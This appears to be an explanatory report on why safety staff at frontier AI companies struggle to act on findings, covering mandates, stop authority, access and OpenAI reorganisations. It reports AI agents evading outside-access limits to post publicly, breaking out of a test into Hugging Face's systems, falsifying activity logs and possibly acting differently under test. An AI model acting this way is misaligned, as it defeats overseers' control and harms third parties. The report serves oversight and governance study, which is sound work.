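# Structural obstacles that keep AI companies' safety staff from acting on their findings

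## What safety teams do, and what acting on a finding requires

Frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ safety staff to find out what those models can do and to keep them within limits. These employees often learn of a problem before anyone outside the company does. What happens next depends partly on their skill, but also on what the company lets them examine, which risks it assigns them, whom they report to, and whether anyone has to act on their findings.

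Safety teams' work exists because engineers train a model on data rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Training produces a vast set of learned numbers, the model weights. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Alex Mallen of the safety group Redwood Research compared the process to growing something. Whoever holds the weights can run, alter and inspect the model, but nobody can simply read from them how it will behave. Companies therefore test a model much as they would test a person, by setting it a task and watching. According to Axios, every frontier company now has a team trying to work out what its own AI is doing.

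### Evaluation teams and containment teams

An evaluation team tests a company's models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Many of its tests resemble exams. In ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test that OpenAI runs, an AI agent (a model that works through a task on its own, using software tools) has to exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden answer. The test has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model before July 2026. OpenAI ran these tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have, because a refusal would hide what the model can do.

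A containment team isolates and monitors models during training, testing and internal use, and responds when a model exceeds its limits. Its basic tool is the sandbox, a virtual computer that runs the model's actions so that they cannot affect anything outside it. Monitoring software tracks the model's actions and raises an alert when something looks wrong.

Companies don't always divide safety work as neatly as these two names suggest. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) listed a preparedness team that forecasts and measures dangerous abilities, research teams for safety and alignment (getting models to do what people intend), and platform safety teams that monitor models in public use and pass on what they learn. A job advertisement, OpenAI's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, lists mitigation and coordination as well as measurement among the preparedness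 team's tasks, so the people who measure a danger may also work on the safeguards against it. OpenAI has also advertised a post on loss of control, which involves building monitoring, detection and containment across its products and internal systems, and another on overseeing agents that act on their own. These advertisements describe what OpenAI wants from a recruit, and the actual job may differ.

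An evaluation team's finding is typically a result plus a judgement about what it means. For example, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's rules class as Critical.

Containment findings look more like incident notes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one involving a model the company had built to work alone for very long periods. Staff gave it the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's own instructions ask entrants to submit on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions,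 spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, and posted its results there. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

### The path from observation to action

After this and similar incidents OpenAI paused internal use of the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and later restored limited access. A finding has to pass through five steps to get that far, and each step needs something that the company must supply:

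1. Someone observes the problem, which takes access to the model and to records of what it does.
2. Someone recognises what the observation means, which takes a mandate to look into that kind of risk.
3. The finding reaches a person who can decide, which takes a reporting line that leads there.
4. That person decides, which takes authority.
5. Staff carry out the decision while it can still change the outcome, which takes time.

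The list simplifies. Skill matters throughout, and a finding may go back and forth between steps when a manager asks for more evidence.

Evaluators need access to the right checkpoint, a saved version of the model from a particular moment in training, because a later version may do things that an earlier one could not. For some tests they also need the weights. Containment staff need deployment data: the transcripts, logs and monitoring alerts that record what a model did in use. Tests alone are not enough. OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed the behaviour in its long-running model, and the company says it caught the problem because internal use was limited and monitored.

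A team's mandate is the work the company has formally assigned it, including which models and risks it covers, at which stage, and with what power. The mandate affects what the team recognizes as a problem, because people notice what it is their job to notice. An engineer who keeps a file server running would see strange traffic as a nuisance to clear up, while a colleague assigned to find agents that communicate without permission would see it as a possible sign of that communication.

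Companies decide in advance part of what a finding means. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A threshold is a level of ability or risk in that policy that should trigger extra safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) also published the Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

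Thresholds work best for what a test can score. They help less when a model obeys one instruction and ignores another, because someone then has to judge whether ignoring it was a slip or a sign of a larger problem. According to Axios, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that auditing models for alignment was starting to get very hard and would need new techniques.

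A team's reporting line is the chain of managers it answers to, who set its budget, pay and priorities. Formal test results can have a defined route to top management. According to OpenAI's explanation of its revised framework, a Capabilities Report covers whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report covers the protections against the risk. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews both and makes a recommendation to top management. An odd log entry doesn't produce such a report by itself. Leaders learn of it only if somebody passes it on, and different teams may hold different pieces of the evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One OpenAI team had seen warning signs in May, but according to OpenAI, their significance was not apparent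 to the leaders handling a related security incident on July 5.

A safety team can have advisory authority or stop authority. Advisory authority is the right to make recommendations, which someone else may reject. Stop authority is the power to halt a training run, a test, internal use or a release without first persuading its owner. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has advisory authority. The company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. An override is a decision by management to proceed against a safety team's recommendation.

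Letting work continue is also a decision, and it can fall to whoever is on call. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff at OpenAI looked into suspicious agent activity two weeks before the intrusion and concluded that the evaluation did not need to stop. That choice does not prove that the process for acting on findings failed, since the staff may have had the right information and judged the matter minor. Determining whether it failed requires knowing what information they had and what they were free to do.

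Safety staff also have to act in time. OpenAI closed the GitHub submission quickly, but other entrants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Opus 4.7, a model from the rival company Anthropic. The material was a training technique and the harm was slight, but closing the page would have been just as useless if the model had published a copy of its own weights.

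The case is still one of the better public examples of a finding that led to action. OpenAI had no legal duty to act, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out, and an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that withdrawing the well-loved system had slowed internal work. OpenAI did not publish who first noticed the posting, who ordered the pause or how many days passed in between, so outsiders know that the finding led to a decision but not how easily. Transformer put the gap between the incident and its public disclosure at ten weeks or more.

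### Technical and institutional control

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish two meanings of "control". Technical control means that someone can monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. A company may have technical control without institutional control, for example if it has a working switch but no employee is allowed to press it on their own judgement.

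Full authority to stop a model, in turn, is of little use if the model has already left its sandbox or if the records are false. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that agents falsified their own activity logs during the July incident. A manager who relied on those logs would have based decisions on false information.

Their four conditions closely match the five steps. Information depends on access and on a mandate to interpret what staff see. Independence depends largely on the reporting line, because a manager who wants the launch to go ahead may also set the pay of the person who objects. Authority and time appear in both lists.

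Rosenbacke and colleagues want to know, by name, who can stop an AI system. They do not count the ability to warn, audit, publish or recommend as control. They point to rocket launches, where a "no-go" from any one station holds the rocket and nobody has to win an argument first. They regard a stop authority that nobody has used or tested as only a claim. They care most about how many decisions changed after a challenge. They do not want the number of stops used as a score, because frequent stops may reflect alert supervision or poor work earlier on.

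The paper argues largely by analogy with banking, aviation, medicine and other fields, and concedes that the theories it draws on do not establish that its proposals would work. The distinction is useful even if the proposals are not. Letting every worried employee order a stop would also have drawbacks, because alarms are often false. OpenAI called the first version of its new safeguards for the long-running model deliberately conservative, and has since been tuning them to interrupt less.

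Those technical safeguards also depend on a person's judgment. The new monitor follows a task as a whole, can pause the session and alerts the user. The user, in this case an employee, then examines the session and may let the model continue if the alarm was false. This is reasonable for small problems, but the employee is probably waiting for the task to finish, so it would be weak protection against a serious problem unless somebody else also had to review the session.

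Outsiders can test technical control by attacking it. David Rein of METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) describe the exercise in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a similar check on institutional control, with a stop that people have used or have tested in front of an independent observer.

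### Why the work begins before release

A safety check at release comes late because internal deployment, the use of a model by the company's own staff or systems, can start long before then. Some models are never released. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, updated 2026) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as other models that were apparently used internally before release. The research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion in July had been in testing since May 7, and OpenAI did not intend to release it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

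Writers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Meta reserves the term for models that only its own personnel can use. Charnock and colleagues object that this leaves out a publicly available model that also does sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training code or evaluating other models, and they define it by the model's task instead. Their point matters for safety staff because a model can still pose internal risks after its release. The broader sense of the term covers any use by the company's own staff or systems, whether or not the model is ever released.

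Internal use can also be riskier than public use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies differences in how companies configure the models, who or what has access to them, and what the models do. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Some systems direct other AI systems with little human involvement. A model that writes research code could affect later models.

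METR assessed this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from mid-February to mid-March 2026, with access to each company's most capable internal models, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In July, OpenAI disclosed two actual incidents within two days, the GitHub posting and its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, both involving models that the public had never used. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

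People outside a company see little of this stage. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use, by default every three months, but Transformer found that the reports are private, the law sets no minimum content, and a single adviser in the state's emergency office is assigned to review them. So employees usually make the first observation.

Embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents, could widen that circle. According to ITPro, OpenAI has signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for a first round of assessments, in which the assessors may, depending on the work, see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems and talk to the engineers responsible. Such access helps assessors notice a problem and understand what it means. Rosenbacke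 and colleagues object that evaluators who can only look and warn still need someone else to do the stopping.

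## Unclear mandates and risks that no team owns

Safety staff can see a problem and not act on it because it isn't their responsibility. Companies sometimes don't define which models or risks a team covers, at what stage it gets involved, or what power it has. What happens to a finding depends on which of these is undefined.

### Four gaps in a mandate

Companies keep changing their models, so someone has to decide when a changed model counts as a new one that needs fresh tests. Google DeepMind's answers to the survey behind the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, show how unclear this can be. The company said that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and release, and that the summary in the model's public documentation had not mentioned them. It also said that, for the purposes of its safety framework,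 its last "new" flagship model was the earlier 3.0 Pro. In another answer, however, it offered the 3.1 Pro documentation as a description of the tests on its last release of a new model. The changes may well have been harmless, but without a firm rule on what counts as new, people can keep relying on test results for versions that evaluators never tested.

Some dangers come from a combination of abilities, so a specialist in one of them may not be able to trigger a safeguard alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach High for hacking ability. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, outside experts claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had failed to add the required safeguards against misalignment. These safeguards should catch a model that hides its abilities or works against its developers' intentions.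 OpenAI replied that its framework required them only if high hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not demonstrated. On this reading, a hacking evaluator could correctly report High without triggering the misalignment safeguards until someone had also measured autonomy. That can work if someone is responsible for combining the two results.

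A third gap concerns when a team gets to examine a model. OpenAI told the institute that outside evaluators had completed their safety tests only after broad internal deployment, which the survey defines as many teams having access for normal use. Results that arrive then can still delay a release, but to act on them inside the company, managers have to take a tool away from colleagues who already rely on it. OpenAI's answer covers only outside tests, and its own evaluators may have finished earlier.

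If nobody has settled who may halt a model, each person who receives a finding can pass it on and reasonably feel they have done their part. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. Its reviewers also noted that Meta's framework gives the board no stated power over deployment decisions, and that xAI has no defined decision-making authority. They credited Anthropic with having a Responsible Scaling Officer, a named person who is accountable for its framework. These judgements rest on published documents and on company answers that the institute cannot verify. A company may have a clearer rule than it has made public, but the rule can help staff act on a finding only if they know about it.

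### Who covers internal models

The gaps in which models and stages are covered overlap in internal deployment, where a model may work for months without going through the checks that come with a release. In two rounds of its survey, in late 2025 and mid-2026, the institute asked companies what they require before staff use a model widely.

In the first round, OpenAI referred the Future of Life Institute to its framework's rule on safeguards for Critical models during development. OpenAI said it had no such models and expected to update the framework before it had any. It named no requirement for models below Critical, although as Nolan describes the framework, a High rating should also require safeguards against misalignment when staff use the model heavily for research. Another company said it had no formal risk-management requirements for internal deployment, and a third said it required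 the same effort for internal and external use.

By the second round, OpenAI had changed its emphasis and told the Future of Life Institute that High hacking ability makes internal deployment a risk in its own right, even if no employee misuses the model. Its concern was that a model inclined to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research could plausibly succeed if it can also hack and work alone for a long time. OpenAI said it was speeding up work on evaluations, safeguards and operating procedures. It also described a monitoring system in which a second model reads everything an internal coding agent does, including its written reasoning, and raises an alert if the agent departs from what the user wanted or breaks company rules.

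This was progress, but OpenAI described work still under way and chose none of the fixed levels of required testing that the survey offered. The monitoring covered "all standard internal coding agent deployments", which don't obviously include a cybersecurity test with weakened safeguards. Another company reported formal requirements less strict than those for public release. They covered hacking, AI research, scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims) and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested).

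The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026. After the Hugging Face intrusion the following month, outsiders began to ask whether the unreleased model involved had reached Critical. The answer mattered because OpenAI has voluntarily committed, in its framework, to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

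Nolan reports that a model can qualify as Critical for hacking in two ways. It can find and build working exploits for unknown flaws across many well-defended real systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed that it did on a plain reading, since the agents had worked independently over a weekend and chained several unknown flaws together. But he thought this could be disputed, because the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels" and the intrusion may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system.

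OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the standard. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, under the oversight of its Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report.

OpenAI's procedure for rating a model starts from a Capabilities Report and suits models that evaluators have tested before a launch. An attack on another company is evidence about a model's abilities, but it isn't a test score. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release also has no launch date by which someone must rate it. OpenAI may have settled the rating privately. Later that summer, it raised the question of Astra's rating on its own initiative, so the procedure can work during development when someone starts it.

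The intrusion also weakened OpenAI's argument from February. OpenAI's models had reportedly operated on their own for days, which seems to be the long-range autonomy that GPT-5.3-Codex had supposedly lacked. If so, the framework called for the extra safeguards even under OpenAI's narrower reading, and the Midas Project's founder asked where they were.

Outside assessors now examine some of these risks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, dates OpenAI's agreements with four organisations to November 16, 2026. Apollo Research will place a team of six at the company for four months, partly to assess whether models have tried to work against their developers during internal use. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), according to ITPro. Goodfire analyses models during training, and Transluce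 looks for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Each organisation has its own subject, so OpenAI will still need someone to read the four sets of results together. It will also need someone to take over the work when the assessors leave.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which measured dangerous abilities in its models, at the end of July. According to the report, as summarized in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams took over responsibility for subjects such as biological risk and hacking, and the company called this streamlining as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

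"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web on August 18. The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. It gave the same statement to the Indian news site ETV Bharat, which published *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web updated Constantin's article that day. The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

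In both accounts, different senior people are responsible for different dangers, which is more agreement than the headlines suggest. Constantin describes that arrangement as undisputed and adds that nobody appears to have lost a job. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February to lead Preparedness, was staying to work on AI systems that improve themselves. That work fits either account, because self-improvement is one of the three subjects OpenAI listed.

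They disagree on whether these people still form a team. OpenAI's statement names the subjects and the executive above them, but nobody who leads Preparedness as a whole. Constantin's original article concluded that no single team now has a complete overview, though OpenAI could answer that Jain does.

The boundaries were already unclear before July. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies to list their safety research teams, OpenAI named eight "subteams and projects" under two leaders. It listed Preparedness and dangerous capability evaluations separately, without explaining how they divided the work. An outsider could not tell from the list who owned a given risk, though employees might have known.

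It matters who puts together the evidence from different subjects. OpenAI's own survey answer describes a dangerous internal model that combines hacking ability, long-range autonomy and an inclination to work against its developers. Under the August arrangement, the cybersecurity leader would hold evidence on the first, and the self-improvement leader and alignment researchers might hold evidence on the other two. Jain is the first person named whose job spans the three preparedness subjects. Alignment may join them only one level higher, under Mia Glaese, to whom Jain began reporting in July. This could work well if the leaders meet often and share raw results. If each reports upward only what looks alarming within their own subject, three mildly worrying results may never reach the same person.

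The change also came as senior staff were leaving OpenAI. Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams there, left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Others left over the summer, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. Departures remove people who knew informally who was handling what, and staff depend on that knowledge more when the written mandates are vague. They don't show that a risk has lost its owner, however.

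### Earlier closures

OpenAI had dissolved three other teams concerned with long-term safety or its mission since 2024. The first was Superalignment, which was meant to work out within four years how to keep AI systems safe even if they were far more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. The company said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research. But Leike said that products had come to take precedence over safety culture, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) report in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. His team reportedly never received all the computing power OpenAI had promised it.

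OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. The team studied whether the company and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Miles Brundage, the team's senior adviser, left because he wanted to publish more freely and work independently. He wrote in his farewell message that the team's economists would move under OpenAI's new chief economist and the remaining staff would join other teams, but he gave no reason for ending the team. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

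The third was Mission Alignment, which OpenAI created in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. Çıtak's *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (2026) dates the closure to February 2026 and places it in the context of a wider effort to integrate safety and mission work into research and product groups.

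In each case the staff or their work moved to other parts of the company, so the closures alone don't prove that OpenAI was doing less safety work. Headcount is better evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained by that August. He said people had given up individually rather than staging an organised walkout. This is a former employee's estimate, and it covers only AGI safety staff and leaves out anyone hired since.

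The closures do show how often work changed hands. Brundage arranged for some AGI Readiness projects to pass to Mission Alignment. Sixteen months later that team had closed too, and Achiam left OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Any of those projects still under way would by then have needed a third team. Moving a team can also lead its members to leave. One policy researcher who had worked on dangerous-capability evaluations left soon after AGI Readiness closed and cited the closure as a reason.

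### One central team or specialists in every group

A central safety team can compare results across subjects, use the same methods from one model to the next, and look for dangers that fall between two specialities. Its members can also be more independent, because they don't work for the person whose model they are judging. For these reasons, the Preparedness arrangement matters even if every individual expert stayed.

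A central team may also work apart from the people developing the model. If it first sees a model shortly before launch, researchers have already chosen the training data and the model's tools, and changing them would be expensive. Other staff may come to treat safety as somebody else's job.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued for integration in July 2026, when the company placed its safety and research teams under Glaese. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes him as wanting safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Another good argument for integration is technical, since someone who helped build a training environment can often tell a software bug from a model that has learned to cheat, while an evaluator from another department might need days to find out.

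Chen also wrote to staff that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". This supports putting one executive in charge of both research and safety. It is a weaker argument for dividing dangers among separate specialists below that executive, because more owners mean more handovers, and a faster pace leaves less time for each. OpenAI did both that summer, bringing safety and research together at the top and splitting the work on dangerous abilities by subject further down.

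Other companies combine the two approaches. Anthropic reported separate teams for alignment science, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), safeguards and adversarial testing, alongside its Responsible Scaling Officer. Alibaba Cloud has a safety team for its Qwen models and a company-wide security team, which the Future of Life Institute listed among the company's strengths. The Chinese company Z.ai has a central Safety Center with more than ten technical staff, but described its mission only as immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's restrictions. A central team with such a narrow mandate would leave no one responsible for dangerous abilities and loss of control, just as scattered specialists might.

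The arrangement that seems most likely to work keeps specialists close to development and gives one small group, or one senior person, a written duty to assess the whole model. That group or person would need the specialists' raw results as well as their conclusions. This judgement is based on argument, because no company has published how many findings led to action before and after a reorganisation.

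The closest research predates today's frontier safety teams and concerns "responsible AI" staff, who work on issues such as fairness, privacy and transparency. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) and *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) each drew on interviews with about 25 practitioners. Rakova and colleagues found that companies often acted only after outside pressure, such as bad publicity. Many of the people they interviewed had no mandate for this work. They did it on top of their formal jobs, and their employers' performance measures gave them little credit for it.

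Ali and colleagues studied people whose companies had assigned them to address ethical problems, and found three obstacles. Companies put product launches first. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and ethical problems were hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations cut staff off from the knowledge and working relationships they depended on, so raising an issue became a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised groups.

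Interviews with so few people can show how an obstacle works but not how common it is. Measurement is probably less of a problem for a team that can report a hacking score. The finding on reorganisations carries over more easily. An evaluator who has spotted something odd needs to know whom to call, and after a reshuffle the person who would have understood may be in another team or at another company. ETV Bharat reported that some OpenAI employees saw the repeated reshuffles of 2026 as a sign of instability. Such reshuffles disrupt both central and embedded safety staff, which is a reason to consider that disruption as well as the merits of the new structure.

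## Access to models, data, computing power and testing time

Even a team with a clear mandate can only judge what the company lets it examine. An evaluator testing a model's hacking ability may get the model itself, its training records and a month to study them, or only a chat window and a few days. Less access limits which conclusions the evidence can support, and a manager who wants to release the model can fairly object to any conclusion that goes beyond that evidence.

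### What a tester can learn at each level

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside testing of frontier models has gone through an API, an interface that lets a program send text to a model and get its answers back. A tester who can query the finished model needs only one success to show that it is capable of something. Showing that it is incapable is much harder, because when it fails, the model may have refused, a filter may have blocked its answer, or the tester may have explained the task badly. Companies also often show testers only a summary of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

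Helpful-only versions of a model remove the refusals, so they give a better idea of what a criminal could do after getting round the safeguards. Refusals can also hold up investigators. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) recount in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that when researchers from METR and Redwood Research used an OpenAI model to analyse records of the July intrusion, the company's cybersecurity filters got in their way until OpenAI switched them off. Tests on a helpful-only version can't show whether the released product's safeguards work, so evaluators need both versions.

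Testers can repeat a test on earlier checkpoints of a model to see when an ability or habit appeared. OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Comparing checkpoints can't explain why a change happened, and a result from an early checkpoint may no longer hold for the released version.

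Fine-tuning means training a model further on a small set of examples. If a few hundred examples bring out a skill that ordinary prompts did not, the model probably had most of that skill already, and someone who stole the weights could do the same. But the tester can't always tell whether the extra training uncovered the skill or taught it, and a failed attempt may only mean the examples were poor.

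A tester with access to the weights can also study activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Researchers look for patterns in them that go with a particular idea, such as "this code is unsafe". They then strengthen or suppress a pattern to directly test whether it affects the model's behaviour. The method is immature. A pattern may track something that merely accompanies the idea, and nobody can yet identify everything a model has learned.

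Testers can use training data and records of which behaviour earned a reward to explain why a model does something. They might find, for example, that a faulty scoring program rewarded cheating. To find out how often the model cheats in practice, they need deployment data, which also covers situations nobody thought to test. But deployment logs contain only what the company recorded, and they can't show what the model would have done in circumstances that never arose.

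A tester may have logs without weights, or weights without training data, so these levels of access have no strict order. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, instead grade whole audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest of their four levels, which they regard as the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and his co-authors think the upper two levels are not yet feasible.

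### One suspicion, followed through the levels

An evaluator might notice that a model follows instructions in formal tests, while engineers complain that it ignores instructions in everyday work. The model may be recognising tests and behaving better in them, the everyday tasks may be harder, or the engineers may be using a different version.

An evaluator with access only to the finished model can write each task in two forms, one that looks like an exam, with an invented company and a tidy set of files, and one that looks like real work. In a made-up example, the model breaks an instruction in 2 of 200 exam-like runs and 18 of 200 realistic ones. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The evaluator can report that the two forms lead to different behaviour, but not that the model recognises tests, since the realistic tasks may also be longer or more confusing.

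A helpful-only version can help rule out one innocent explanation for the gap, which is that safety training made the model cautious. If the gap disappears in that version, caution probably caused it, though the comparison is imperfect because the company trained the two versions differently. An evaluator who can also read the raw chain of thought may find remarks that a task looks like a test. Such remarks would show that the model raised the possibility, but not that it acted on it, and finding none wouldn't rule out that it did.

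The evaluator then runs the 400 tasks on ten checkpoints and finds that the gap opens during one stage of reinforcement learning. That narrows the search for a cause to a few weeks of training.

Fine-tuning can show whether the model can distinguish tests from real work. The evaluator trains a copy on only a few examples to label texts as one or the other. If the copy quickly becomes accurate on new texts, the original probably already represented the difference, though it may not have used it.

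To test whether recognising tests made the model follow instructions more often, the evaluator looks for a pattern of activations that separates exam-like tasks from realistic ones, suppresses it, and repeats the experiment. If the model now breaks instructions in about 18 of 200 exam-like runs as well, recognising tests probably did have that effect. Suppressing any pattern can damage a model, so the evaluator should also suppress some random patterns and check that the model still breaks instructions less often in exam-like runs than in realistic ones.

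The training records might then show that automated graders had penalized the model for breaking instructions only in tasks with the tell-tale layout, which would give engineers something to fix. Deployment data would show how much the gap matters. If the model broke instructions in 9 percent of real sessions, the company should not base its release decision on the 1 percent rate from formal tests.

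An evaluator who had stopped after the first experiment would have brought management an odd statistical gap with several possible harmless explanations. Management could reasonably have asked for more evidence, which the evaluator might or might not have been able to supply, depending on the company.

Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI needs a similar combination of access. thezvi lists the four claims about subversion (covert work against a developer's intentions) that Apollo will examine: that training did not encourage it, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Training records bear on the first claim and deployment data on the third, so querying the models alone would not settle all four.

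### The security case for restricting access

Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards, and the company can't get the copy back. Each employee with permission to copy them is another person whom a thief could bribe or whose account a hacker could take over. Logs also raise a privacy problem because they contain what customers and colleagues typed, which may include medical questions, business plans and passwords.

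Companies also guard their models' designs from competitors. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of passing information about those designs to an outside researcher, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. Either way, such cases might make companies hesitant to give more people access to their systems and employees hesitant to help outside investigators.

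Testing can also create the danger it is meant to measure. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had reported incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a cybersecurity test. Some of these tests deliberately lower safeguards, so a company has good reason to ask where a tester will run the model and who will monitor it.

After the July intrusion, OpenAI "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the main model involved "from research access", according to a statement that Wijk and colleagues quote. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use the model either. This makes sense as an emergency measure, because the model had just taken part in an attack on another company. But it also prevented researchers from repeating the events with one condition changed, which is the most direct way to learn why the agents behaved as they did.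 The longer such a restriction lasts, the weaker the case for excluding even a small, closely supervised group of researchers.

Most tests require using a model's weights but not taking a copy away. A company can therefore keep the weights on a secure system, run the tester's experiment there, and return only the results. It can grant separate permissions to query, fine-tune and copy a model, and record each use. Staff can remove names from logs before evaluators read them. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it on site to only part of an audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. Charnock and colleagues propose supervising outside evaluators and making them wait before they take a job with a competitor. Each of these measures takes staff time, so a busy company may find it easier to refuse access.

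### What is public about insiders' access

Very little is public about what any frontier company's own evaluation and containment teams can access. Companies describe their tests and thresholds but seldom say which employees may query a given checkpoint, fine-tune it or read its logs. The terms given to outside evaluators are better documented, but they are only a proxy for employees' access. Employees can probably access more in most respects, since they know whom to ask and don't need a contract for every dataset. However, the lock on the July model also applied to employees, and a company that keeps its designs secret from outsiders may also keep them from much of its own staff.

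The METR and Redwood investigation provides the most detailed account of such terms. METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of incidents like the one in July. OpenAI agreed to a narrower assessment, covering "the model behavior observed during the incident", according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

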